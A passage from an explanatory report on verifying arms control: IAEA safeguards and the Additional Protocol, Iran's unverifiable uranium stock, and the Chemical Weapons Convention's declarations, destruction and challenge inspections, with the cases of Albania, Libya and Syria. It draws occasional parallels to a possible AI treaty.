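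An uncertainty of a few per cent amounts to much more material in a superpower's programme than in a small one. When the US government compared its plutonium records with its actual stock in the 1990s, it had 2.8 tonnes less than recorded, or 350 significant quantities, even though it had every reason to get its own history right. An inspector checking the declaration of a large nuclear power could not rule out a hidden reserve of that size by reconstruction alone. Inspectors also can't use nuclear archaeology to investigate a plant they don't know exists.

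### What the Additional Protocol added

Iraq had hidden nuclear plants from inspectors, and North Korea had refused to let them investigate their findings further. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model text for a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and more access. Adopting a protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have brought one into force.

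The older agreement asks mainly about nuclear material and the plants that hold it. The Protocol also asks about the other things a state would need for a secret programme. A member must declare:

- its uranium mines and ore-processing plants
- research on enrichment, reprocessing and other parts of the fuel cycle, even if no nuclear material is involved
- the use and contents of every building on a nuclear site
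- factories that make key equipment, such as the rotors of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that most enrichment plants use
- exports of such equipment and, when the agency asks, imports
- its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

These declarations let the agency compare one part of a programme with another. If a state makes 5,000 centrifuge rotors but its declared plant has 3,000 centrifuges, inspectors can ask about the other 2,000 rotors. Iraq would have found it much harder to use Tuwaitha as it did in the 1980s, because it would have had to describe the buildings next to the reactors.

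The Protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there. They can visit any place on a declared site to check for undeclared material. They can also visit other declared locations to resolve a question or inconsistency, and can ask to take samples at any location they specify. If the state can't provide access to an undeclared location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, such as letting inspectors take samples nearby. The state can also use managed access to protect commercial or military secrets. Inspectors therefore have much weaker rights under the Protocol than they had in Iraq, where they could search anywhere.

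Environmental sampling lets inspectors learn more from a short visit. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and sends it to a laboratory, where instruments can measure the isotopes in a single particle too small to see. Even well-run enrichment plants release such particles, and cleaning them out of every crack in a building is difficult. If a declared plant is supposed to enrich uranium to 5% and the cloth holds particles enriched to 60%, the state has to explain where they came from.

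Traces of enriched uranium can have an innocent explanation, or at least one other than undeclared enrichment at the site. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Iranian sites where Iran said it had made none. Iran replied that the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. After comparing the particles with parts from Pakistan, the agency concluded that the evidence largely supported this. Inspectors can tell from a particle that enriched uranium, or something that had touched it, was once in a room, but not how much there was, and often not when.

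Having to write a fuller declaration can lead a state to disclose what it had omitted. South Korea's Protocol entered into force in 2004, and that summer the South Korean government disclosed that scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000 without reporting it. The amount had no military importance, but nuclear accounting had not detected it in four years.

### Why the broader conclusion is a judgement

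For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the agency can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities that year. It can do so only if it has found no indication that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities. In the early 2020s it drew this conclusion for a little over 70 states a year. About 60 others had both agreements, but the agency had not finished evaluating them.

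Inspectors check declared material largely by measuring a sample of the declared items. Undeclared material has no list to sample from, so analysts consider the state as a whole and work out the routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb, such as mining ore secretly, converting it to gas and enriching it in a hidden plant. They then look for the traces each step would leave. They draw on the state's declarations, inspection results, environmental samples, satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and intelligence from other governments. Some AI proposals borrow this whole-state assessment.

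Failure to find anything should lower suspicion, but by an amount that depends on how good the search was. Suppose that analysts begin by thinking there is a 5% chance that a state has a secret plant. If their search would find such a plant 60% of the time, and it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%:

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 0.02

If the search would find it 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 4%. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody can measure the figures that go into it. The agency can't test its analysts on a known set of secret enrichment plants the way it can test a radiation detector on a known sample of plutonium, and it has no experience with the plants that states have hidden best.

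Russia and some other governments have complained that whole-state assessments could let the agency treat states differently for political reasons, and that intelligence from one government about another may be slanted or false. The agency replies that it checks such information against its own. Ignoring intelligence would also be risky, since it led inspectors to Iraq's calutrons and to the buildings at Yongbyon. A more mechanical system that treated every state alike would be easier to defend, but a government planning to cheat could predict it more easily.

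### Iran: losing track of a measured stock

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003, after the exposure of an enrichment plant it was building at Natanz, but never brought it into force. It applied the Protocol provisionally until 2006 and again under the 2015 agreement, which limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the Protocol and modified Code 3.1. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that made Iran's centrifuges.

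Inspectors still regularly checked Iran's declared uranium and could measure what the known plants were producing. But by late 2024 the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's output and stocks of centrifuges and their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, as its director general, Rafael Grossi, acknowledged in World Nuclear News' *Iran signals willingness to halt stockpile expansion, Grossi says*. It therefore no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran might have for an unknown plant.

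The agency also had evidence of earlier omissions. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to co-operate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. According to Reuters, Iran declared the new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and the agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

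Inspections continued until the day the war started, so the agency has a detailed estimate of what Iran held then. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's reports and the plants' past operation. If all 440.9 kg were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

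This figure is unusually exact for a national stockpile, but it describes 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot update it. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for safety reasons, and in July Iran adopted a law suspending co-operation. An agreement signed in Cairo in September set out procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November inspectors had visited many of the facilities that had not been bombed, but none of those that had. On 20 November, after the Board passed another resolution, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

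In February 2026 the agency noticed regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its 20% and 60% enriched uranium. It asked to go in and check the stock, but Iran refused, citing the attacks and continuing threats. The agency also offered to examine the new enrichment plant's design at an office in Tehran if it could not visit the site, but this made no progress either.

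The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped. Since then the agency has been able to inspect only the Bushehr power station, in June and again in September. Grossi said in March that he believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was still in the Isfahan tunnels, but the agency had no access to check. In its June report the agency said it could provide no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency's guidelines call for inspectors to verify such highly enriched material every month.

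On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. Both can veto Council decisions, so action there is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador argued that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites materially impossible.

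By November Iran was telling the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*, 2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed that the agency's information must be kept confidential. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's security concern has some basis, because a list of where its uranium is would also help anyone planning another strike. But the agency maintains that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances.

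If inspectors return, they will first try to recover the old stock. Suppose they find 399 of the 440.9 kg. The missing 42 kg would contain about one significant quantity of uranium-235. The bombing might have burst some containers or buried them in rubble, or Iran might have moved them. Inspectors could search for residue and compare the containers they find with their earlier records. Each container they recovered would reduce the uncertainty by ruling out that its uranium was hidden elsewhere.

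Finding all 440.9 kg would account for that stock but would not show that Iran had made no more. Before the war, Iran also had about 6,000 kg of uranium enriched up to 5%, which could be enriched further, and an unknown number of centrifuges. Inspectors would have to account for that uranium, find the centrifuges and establish whether anyone had run them since June 2025. The agency says that without the Additional Protocol it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material.

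## The Chemical Weapons Convention: declaration, scheduled destruction and challenge inspection

The governments that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted declared stocks to reach zero, so that inspectors would eventually have none left to track. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have to track declared uranium and plutonium for as long as the material exists. The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It gives every member the right to request a short-notice inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared places.

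### An inventory that inspectors can count against

Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare its chemical weapons, production plants and past transfers, along with a plan for destroying the weapons and plants. *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, the treaty's annex on stockpiles as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires the state to give each chemical's name, structural formula and total weight at each site. For filled munitions, the state must also give the type, calibre, number of items and nominal weight of agent in each. An entry might list 2,000 artillery shells of 155 mm calibre, each with 3 kg of the nerve agent sarin, for a total of 6 tonnes.

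Some weapons carry two chemicals that are less toxic than nerve agent and form it only when they mix. A state must declare both, and it must count the key ingredient as the weight of nerve agent it would yield in a perfect reaction. The state therefore can't shrink its declared stock by storing the ingredients separately.

Under the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, a state declaring a production plant must name its owners and every company that has operated it since 1946, and give its location down to the building number. The state must also report past transfers and receipts of more than a tonne of a chemical in a year, with the dates and the other country's name. The OPCW can compare one state's shipments with another's receipts, much as the IAEA does with nuclear exports. If a state's records from before 1970 are incomplete, it may supply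 what it still has and explain the gaps.

Article III of the Convention also lets a state leave out weapons that it buried on its territory before 1977 and has not dug up, and weapons dumped at sea before 1985. A declaration can therefore be legally complete and still omit weapons that exist.

### Counting and sealing the store

By the time it submits the declaration, the state must stop moving weapons out of its stores, except to a destruction plant. Workers may maintain the weapons but may not replace the agent or the shell bodies.

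Inspectors arrive soon afterwards. They can count everything at the site, everything in buildings they choose, or every item of a chosen type. As they count, they install seals that show whether anyone has removed stock, which makes it hard to move counted shells into a bunker the inspectors haven't reached. The seals come off when the count is complete, unless the two sides agree to keep them.

Counting shells doesn't establish what is inside them, so inspectors can choose items for sampling and attach a unique tag to each that reveals any attempt to remove it. Opening a live nerve-agent shell is dangerous, and the annex lets the sampling wait until the shell reaches the destruction plant.

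Until the store is empty, inspectors keep returning to make sure that nobody has taken anything away. They give 48 hours' notice, but the state can't predict when they will come. They can also leave monitoring instruments on site.

### The destruction schedule and what became of it

The Convention divides declared weapons into three categories. Category 1, the most dangerous, covers weapons based on the chemicals in the treaty's Schedule 1, such as sarin, VX and mustard agent. Category 2 covers weapons based on any other toxic chemical, and Category 3 covers empty munitions and specialised equipment. States had to destroy Categories 2 and 3 in equal yearly amounts within five years.

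States had to destroy 1% of their Category 1 stocks within three years of the Convention's entry into force, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. States could leave more than half of the destruction until the last three years, which gave them time to build plants and learn to run them.

Using percentages also eased the fear of disarming ahead of a rival. Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States roughly 28,000. The gap would be 12,000 tonnes at the start, 6,600 tonnes once both states had destroyed 45% of their stocks, and zero at the end. The annex calls this principle "levelling out".

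A state could ask the Conference of the States Parties, in which all members sit, to extend the final deadline by up to five years, to 29 April 2012. Russia and the United States both received the full extension and missed the new deadline. Russia did not open its first destruction plant until December 2002, more than two years after the original 1% deadline. In the United States, local opposition to incinerators delayed the work, and the last two sites had to develop other methods. The treaty did not provide for a second extension. In December 2011 the Conference decided that the late states should finish as soon as they could and report more often, without declaring them in violation. The delay did limited harm to verification, because the remaining weapons stayed on the list and under inspection.

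Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. The United States had committed to finishing by 30 September 2023, according to Israel National News, and destroyed its last rocket, which was filled with sarin, at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky on 7 July that year. No declared stockpile then remained anywhere. The OPCW (2023) reported that it had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes in total. More than nine-tenths of this had belonged to Russia and the United States.

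### How inspectors know that the weapons are gone

Inspectors watch the weapons' destruction from start to finish. The state must supply the destruction plant's drawings, flow rates, temperatures and expected efficiency in advance. At least 60 days before work begins, it must let inspectors in to supervise and test the monitoring equipment. It must notify them at least four hours before each shipment leaves the store. Inspectors count the weapons on arrival, then monitor the holding area, the destruction of the agent, the end product, and the cutting or crushing of the metal parts.

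If 500 of the 2,000 shells in the earlier example leave their bunker, 500 should arrive at the plant and yield about 1.5 tonnes of sarin, and 1,500 should remain in the bunker. Inspectors can count shells one by one, so they avoid most of the measurement error that makes a plutonium plant's balance hard to interpret.

FAS's copy of the annex defines destruction as converting a chemical "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons. States must also make munitions permanently unusable. They may not dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. Armies had used all three methods before.

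How hard destruction is to reverse depends on the chemistry. Incineration breaks sarin down into simple compounds such as carbon dioxide, water and acids. Hot water turns mustard agent into thiodiglycol, which a chemist can turn back into mustard. The plant at Pueblo, Colorado, therefore used bacteria to break the thiodiglycol down. The OPCW said it would keep monitoring waste disposal at the last two American plants after the weapons were destroyed.

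A state that has destroyed a chemical agent needs raw materials, time and a plant to make it again, whereas the holder of a deleted model needs only a surviving copy to restore it.

### Declarations from civilian chemical plants

A state that has destroyed its stock could still use its chemical industry to make more. The OPCW monitors the peaceful use of dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military applications, to prevent their diversion into weapons (UK government, 2016). Each member therefore sends the OPCW an annual declaration about certain civilian plants. This part of the Convention is the closest parallel to a commercial AI industry, because the declared activity is legal and the companies have customers and trade secrets.

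What a plant must report depends on the chemical and the quantity, as Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, sets out:

- Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no civilian use. States must declare production above 100 grams a year, and inspectors check these facilities most closely.
- Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large quantities. Thiodiglycol is one of them, with civilian uses in inks and dyes.
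- Schedule 3 chemicals are large-scale industrial products. States must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year.
- For other organic chemicals, the threshold is 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

Many plants in the last group are small and can switch quickly between products, which makes them easier to convert to weapons production. Bertha wants the OPCW to inspect more of them. But the Convention allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country, counting these plants and Schedule 3 plants together. In a country with 1,000 such plants, inspectors would visit each one about once every 50 years on average.

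The inspectorate is also small, at around 100 people according to the American Chemical Society. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) reports that inspectors carried out 6,600 routine inspections between April 1997 and October 2017, at military and civilian sites combined. That is about 320 a year worldwide.

These rules produce a record of what plants make rather than a register of everything that exists. A company reports how much of a Schedule 3 chemical its plant produces, but nobody has to tell the OPCW where each drum is.

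The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, but routine industry declarations depend on fixed lists and thresholds. Bertha gives the example of the Novichok nerve agents, which poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Britain in 2018. The ban already covered them, but industry did not have to declare them until they were added to Schedule 1 in June 2020. An AI treaty that listed regulated models by name or size could fall behind in the same way.

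Trade secrets have not prevented these inspections. In its guidance, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells the officials who escort inspectors to protect the plant's confidential information while clearing up any doubts. In *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, Trapp and Tang (2021) worry more that the system could miss smaller weapons programmes and illegal networks that buy ingredients. They call for a broad review of industry declarations and inspections.

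### What the destruction record cannot prove

The OPCW can give its total to the nearest ten kilograms because it adds up entries that inspectors checked. The total is strong evidence that the declared weapons are gone, but it cannot show that members declared everything. When the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023, Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* reported a belief that some states still kept secret reserves. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty, so it doesn't oblige them to declare anything.

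Syria is the clearest example of how destroying a declared stock can fail to end a weapons programme. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the OPCW had apparently overseen the elimination of Syria's declared programme by 2016, but OPCW investigations later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The OPCW (2026) has since described a visit to a location with undeclared items, some of which Syria might have to declare as chemical weapons.

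The negotiators designed the challenge inspection for weapons kept outside the declared stores and plants.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

Under Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a member that suspects another of a violation can begin by asking it for an explanation. It can ask directly or through the Executive Council, a rotating group of 41 members that oversees compliance day to day. The other state has ten days to reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the member can ask the Council to seek a fuller one, and experts may then examine the evidence.

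Any member can also request a challenge inspection, but the OPCW's own staff cannot start one (NDU Press, 2018). The requesting state sends its request to the Council and the OPCW's director-general at the same time. It names the accused state, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive.

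The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Without those votes, the inspection goes ahead, and the accused state has no right to refuse. This is a stronger legal power than the IAEA's special inspection, which North Korea blocked in 1993 by withholding its consent.

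The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the deadlines that follow. At an undeclared site, the slowest timetable the rules allow is this:

| Hours after the team reaches the point of entry | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| −12 | The accused state has learned which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | It has begun recording all vehicles that leave the site |
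| 24 | It has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 | It has brought the team to the perimeter |
| 108 | It has let the team inside |
| 192 | The team has finished its 84 hours inside, unless the state agrees to extend them |

An accused state may therefore have five days between learning the location and granting access. It has much less time at a declared site, because it must bring the inspection team there within 24 hours and, for most sites, allow access after a briefing of no more than three hours.

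Control of the perimeter is meant to make up for the delay. The accuser draws a line around the site, at least ten metres outside any building. The accused state can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole requested area. Greengarden expects that Syria, for example, would have offered a much narrower perimeter, which this rule forbids. He also worries, more realistically, that a state could propose a larger area, leaving inspectors with more buildings to search and more places where evidence might be hidden. Under the rules, the new area should not be significantly larger than the old one. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the accused state's line becomes final, but the state must also give access within the original line.

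While the dispute continues, the inspectors monitor the exits. They log and film traffic, can inspect departing vehicles, and can take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They cannot search people or private cars. This exemption is tolerable when the suspected item is a tonne of nerve agent or a chemical reactor, but someone could carry an AI model out on a drive in their pocket.

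Once inside, the team works under managed access. The state must allow as much access as it can, but it may take these steps to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment
- log off computers
- limit chemical analysis to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present
- have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random, instead of entering all of them
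- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

The limit on chemical analysis protects the formula of a company's new product when inspectors test a sample from the same room for sarin. If the state keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what is covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The state may not use secrecy to conceal a violation, but inspectors may have trouble telling a legitimate secret from an illegal one.

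British officials tested these managed-access methods in trial inspections of government sites. They concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, provided that its staff prepared carefully (Tucker, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2002). Managed access would be harder to adapt to AI, because a chemical plant can log off its computers during an inspection, but inspectors looking for an AI model would need to search the computers themselves.

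The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to headquarters. The accused state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection's end and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of it. The final report is due within 30 days of the end and presents the facts and assesses how much the state co-operated. The Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to ask for an inspection. An accuser that abused it may have to pay part of the cost.

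### Why no state has used the right

Bertha found that no member had requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first quarter-century, and no request has come to light since. Yet Tucker recounts that by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Several countries had also rehearsed challenge inspections, usually with teams of about ten inspectors.

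Requesting a challenge inspection is politically risky. The accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or an intercepted telephone line, and the accused state may respond with a request of its own. The inspectors may also find nothing. Tucker thinks they are unlikely to find a cache of filled shells and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies, which would leave the accuser arguing over the evidence. Bertha adds that every year without an inspection raises expectations of the first one, which makes it riskier to request.

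Governments have also tried to narrow the right to a challenge inspection. According to Greengarden, China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust consultations before requesting one. The treaty's wording favours the opposite reading, because it says that members "should" consult first "whenever possible" and that this does not affect their right to an inspection. In the United States, both houses of Congress passed language letting the president refuse a challenge inspection on security grounds, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* says directly contradicts the country's treaty obligation. The Senate also stipulated that samples could not leave the country for analysis.

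Many problems never required a challenge inspection. Trapp, a chemist who helped negotiate the Convention and then worked for the OPCW for 13 years, describes the alternatives in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019). Members and staff dealt with shortfalls through informal clarification, technical help and Council decisions that set targets for the state concerned. In his judgement, these methods worked well until sarin and chlorine were used in Syria. The OPCW created special teams, which the treaty had not specifically foreseen, to investigate attacks there and gaps in Syria's declaration. The informal methods suit a government that has made a mistake or lacks money. They explain less well why members have not requested a challenge inspection when they suspected deliberate concealment, because a government hiding weapons has little reason to answer honestly.

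Supporters of challenge inspections argue that they deter cheating even if nobody requests one. A state that wants to hide a weapons plant has to plan for inspectors who might arrive within days, so it may need to keep the plant small, disguise it or give up the idea. The absence of requests does not show whether deterrence works, because it could mean either that the threat has stopped all cheating or that governments are unwilling to ask for inspections.

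The strength of the deterrent depends on the chance that a government requests an inspection and the chance that inspectors find something. Suppose a secret plant faces a 5% chance each year of an inspection at the right address, and inspectors would find convincing evidence 40% of the time. The risk of exposure is then 2% a year, or about 18% over ten years. If the owner concludes that no government will ever request an inspection, the owner will see no risk from challenge inspections, however skilled the inspectors are.

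Syria counts against the deterrence argument, because it used chemical weapons after joining a treaty that allowed any other member to demand an inspection. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors had already made two visits to one of them, the Barzah research centre near Damascus, under a separate Council decision, and reported no activity that broke the treaty. But Syria had known about the first visit more than five weeks in advance, and the inspectors had not seen every area. Greengarden argues that governments with intelligence precise enough to aim missiles at the buildings could have used it to request a challenge inspection instead.

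## Chemical weapons missing from the declarations: Albania, Libya and Syria

Before Syria, Albania and Libya had also left chemical weapons off their declarations under the Convention, Albania by oversight and Libya apparently on purpose. In both cases, the OPCW learned of the omission from the government then in power, not from its inspectors.

### Albania: a forgotten stock

Albania ratified the Convention in 1994 and had reported no chemical weapons when declarations fell due in 1997. In late 2002 its government realised that bunkers in the hills near Tirana held about 16 tonnes of poison, mostly mustard agent, in nearly 600 canisters. The communist regime that ruled until 1991 had apparently imported it from China in the 1970s, and later governments could find no record of the purchase. Albania declared the canisters in March 2003, almost six years late. It burned the poison using funding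 and equipment from the United States, and in July 2007 it became the first country to finish destroying a declared chemical stockpile.

Albania's officials would have told inspectors truthfully that they knew of no chemical weapons, so inspectors could not have caught them lying. The stock was also only about 0.02% of the tonnage that members eventually declared and destroyed. A company that has lost track of an old backup of a regulated AI model could also submit an incomplete list in good faith.

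### Libya: filled shells beside a declared stock

Libya joined the Convention in early 2004, after secret talks with the United States and Britain. Muammar Gaddafi's government declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent in bulk containers, a much larger quantity of ingredients, and more than 3,500 empty aerial bombs. Bulldozers crushed the bombs within weeks while inspectors watched.

Libya began destroying its declared mustard agent in late 2010 and had destroyed about half when the equipment failed in February 2011, the same month an uprising started. When inspectors returned in November, after Gaddafi's death, they found the rest still in storage. That month the new government also reported a second stock. In January 2012 inspectors confirmed that it included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent, although the 2004 declaration had listed no filled munitions.

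The shells had stayed hidden for more than seven years, while inspectors could see that the declared store matched the list. Gaddafi's government never explained the omission. It may have wanted a usable reserve, since an army can't fire mustard agent from a bulk container.

### Syria: the stock that left in 2014

Syria joined the Convention under threat of attack. In August 2013 rockets carrying sarin killed more than 1,300 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syria, then agreed a plan with Russia under which Bashar al-Assad's government would declare its chemical weapons and give them up. The UN Security Council made the plan binding. Syria's declaration covered 26 locations and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, many of them ingredients that its forces would mix into nerve agent shortly before use.

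The OPCW and the UN set up a joint mission to remove the stock during a civil war. Inspectors could not safely reach two of the sites that Syria first declared. For one of these, near Aleppo, they gave Syrian personnel a sealed camera and checked the footage afterwards. The Convention bans transfers, so the Security Council had to authorise other states to take the chemicals. Danish and Norwegian ships collected them at the port of Latakia, and an American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous ones at sea.

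The last cargo left Syria in June 2014. *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) puts the total removed at 1,308 tonnes. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors have since verified the destruction of all of it and of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. The operation was a success if judged only by what Syria had declared.

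### Ten years of questions about the list

In 2014 the OPCW formed a Declaration Assessment Team to check whether Syria's declaration was accurate and complete. Its experts travelled to Damascus for rounds of talks with Syrian officials, interviewed people who had worked on the programme, took samples and compared the results with the declaration. When something didn't match, they recorded it as an outstanding issue and asked for an explanation or an amendment.

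Some doubts arose from the declaration's own figures. Syria at first listed about 1,000 tonnes of its most dangerous chemicals but only about 1,230 empty munitions. That is over 800 kg per munition, far more than most bombs or rockets hold. The ratio did not prove that Syria had hidden munitions, because an army doesn't need a shell for every litre of agent. Reuters reported in 2017 that inspectors could not account for at least 2,000 bomb casings, which Syria said it had converted into ordinary bombs and then used or destroyed. Inspectors could not tell from the accounts alone whether a missing bomb had exploded or been hidden.

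Samples were harder to explain away, because sarin breaks down in the environment into a compound that has no other common source. A trace of that compound on a wall or a pipe is good evidence that someone once handled sarin there. Early samples from a military research centre pointed to work on sarin and VX that Syria had not declared. In 2020 inspectors sampled large storage containers at a declared plant and found undiluted warfare agent that the declaration did not account for. The team also concluded that another plant, which Syria said had never produced chemical weapons, had made nerve agent or loaded it into munitions.

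Syria's chemical attacks were also evidence of undeclared weapons. In April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The last declared ingredients had left the country almost three years earlier, so Syria had either kept some back or made more. Investigators from the OPCW and the UN found that impurities in the sarin matched those in an ingredient from Syria's declared stock, which tied the attack to the government's production process. They could not tell where the remaining material was or how much there was.

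Syria responded by amending its declaration more than a dozen times. In 2014, for example, it added a plant for making ricin, a poison from castor beans. An amendment could account for one finding without revealing the rest of the programme. Sometimes the talks stopped, and according to the United Nations, the 25th round, in late 2023, followed a gap of more than two and a half years. Syria had refused a visa to one of the team's experts.

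In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, declare any weapons it still had, and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights under the treaty, including its vote. By May 2026 Syria had resolved seven of the 26 issues that the OPCW had reported since 2014. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

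Abdulghany, the head of a Syrian human rights group, writes in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that inspectors had long suspected a fraudulent declaration but could not prove it materially. This slightly understates their work, because the samples were material proof that the declaration was wrong, although the inspectors had not found the weapons themselves.

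### What a new government opened up

Assad fled the country in December 2024. When the OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025, the new leadership accepted all of the organisation's mandates in Syria, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Inspection teams began work the following month.

Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme. By late May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples. At that pace, visiting the rest would take four to five more years.

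In August 2025 inspectors sampled decaying barrels buried in the soil and found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. Further samples from the same barrels in January 2026 revealed another agent. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. In March 2026 the OPCW said it had started to reassess the whole programme and draw up a complete inventory of its sites, equipment and munitions, which Syria should have submitted in its 2013 declaration.

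Interviews and documents were as important as access to buildings. Inspectors held several rounds of interviews with former chemical weapons experts. In January the government handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents, and in March three more containing over 7,500 pages. By June Syria's UN ambassador counted 32 inspection visits and more than 60,000 pages, as Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. In October the foreign minister put the number of documents at over 100,000, according to Vesti.az's *В Сирии уничтожили 42 химические авиабомбы*.

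War in the region interrupted the search. The inspectors left on 17 March 2026 because of threats to several locations in Syria. They returned in the spring, and in early May a team set out for high-priority undeclared sites near the northern coast and in the centre of the country. By the time the OPCW reported on 24 May, the team had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

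Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Reuters that at three locations, Syrian teams working with the inspectors had found more than 70 munitions, raw ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing it (Hit 96.7, *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*). They had also found hexamine. The last step in making sarin releases an acid that damages both the agent and its container, and Assad's forces used hexamine to absorb it. Because this was unusual, hexamine had helped investigators link earlier attacks to the Syrian government. Katoub also said Syria had detained 18 suspects, including former major generals.

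The rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta. The bombs were of the type that Syrian aircraft dropped on the towns of Khan Shaykhun and Ltamenah in 2017, Army Times reported.

Russia, which had backed Assad, was unconvinced. Its UN ambassador accused the OPCW of dragging out the issue for political reasons and said that findings against the former government needed clear, verifiable evidence (The National, *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials*, 2026). The new government does have a motive to expose its predecessor. Nanar Hawach of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Arab News that the government treats co-operation on chemical weapons as a way to win sanctions relief. But the OPCW had reported gaps in the declaration for ten years before this government took power, and the discovery fits the OPCW's earlier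 samples and the remains of the weapons used in the attacks.

### From the discovery to a corrected list

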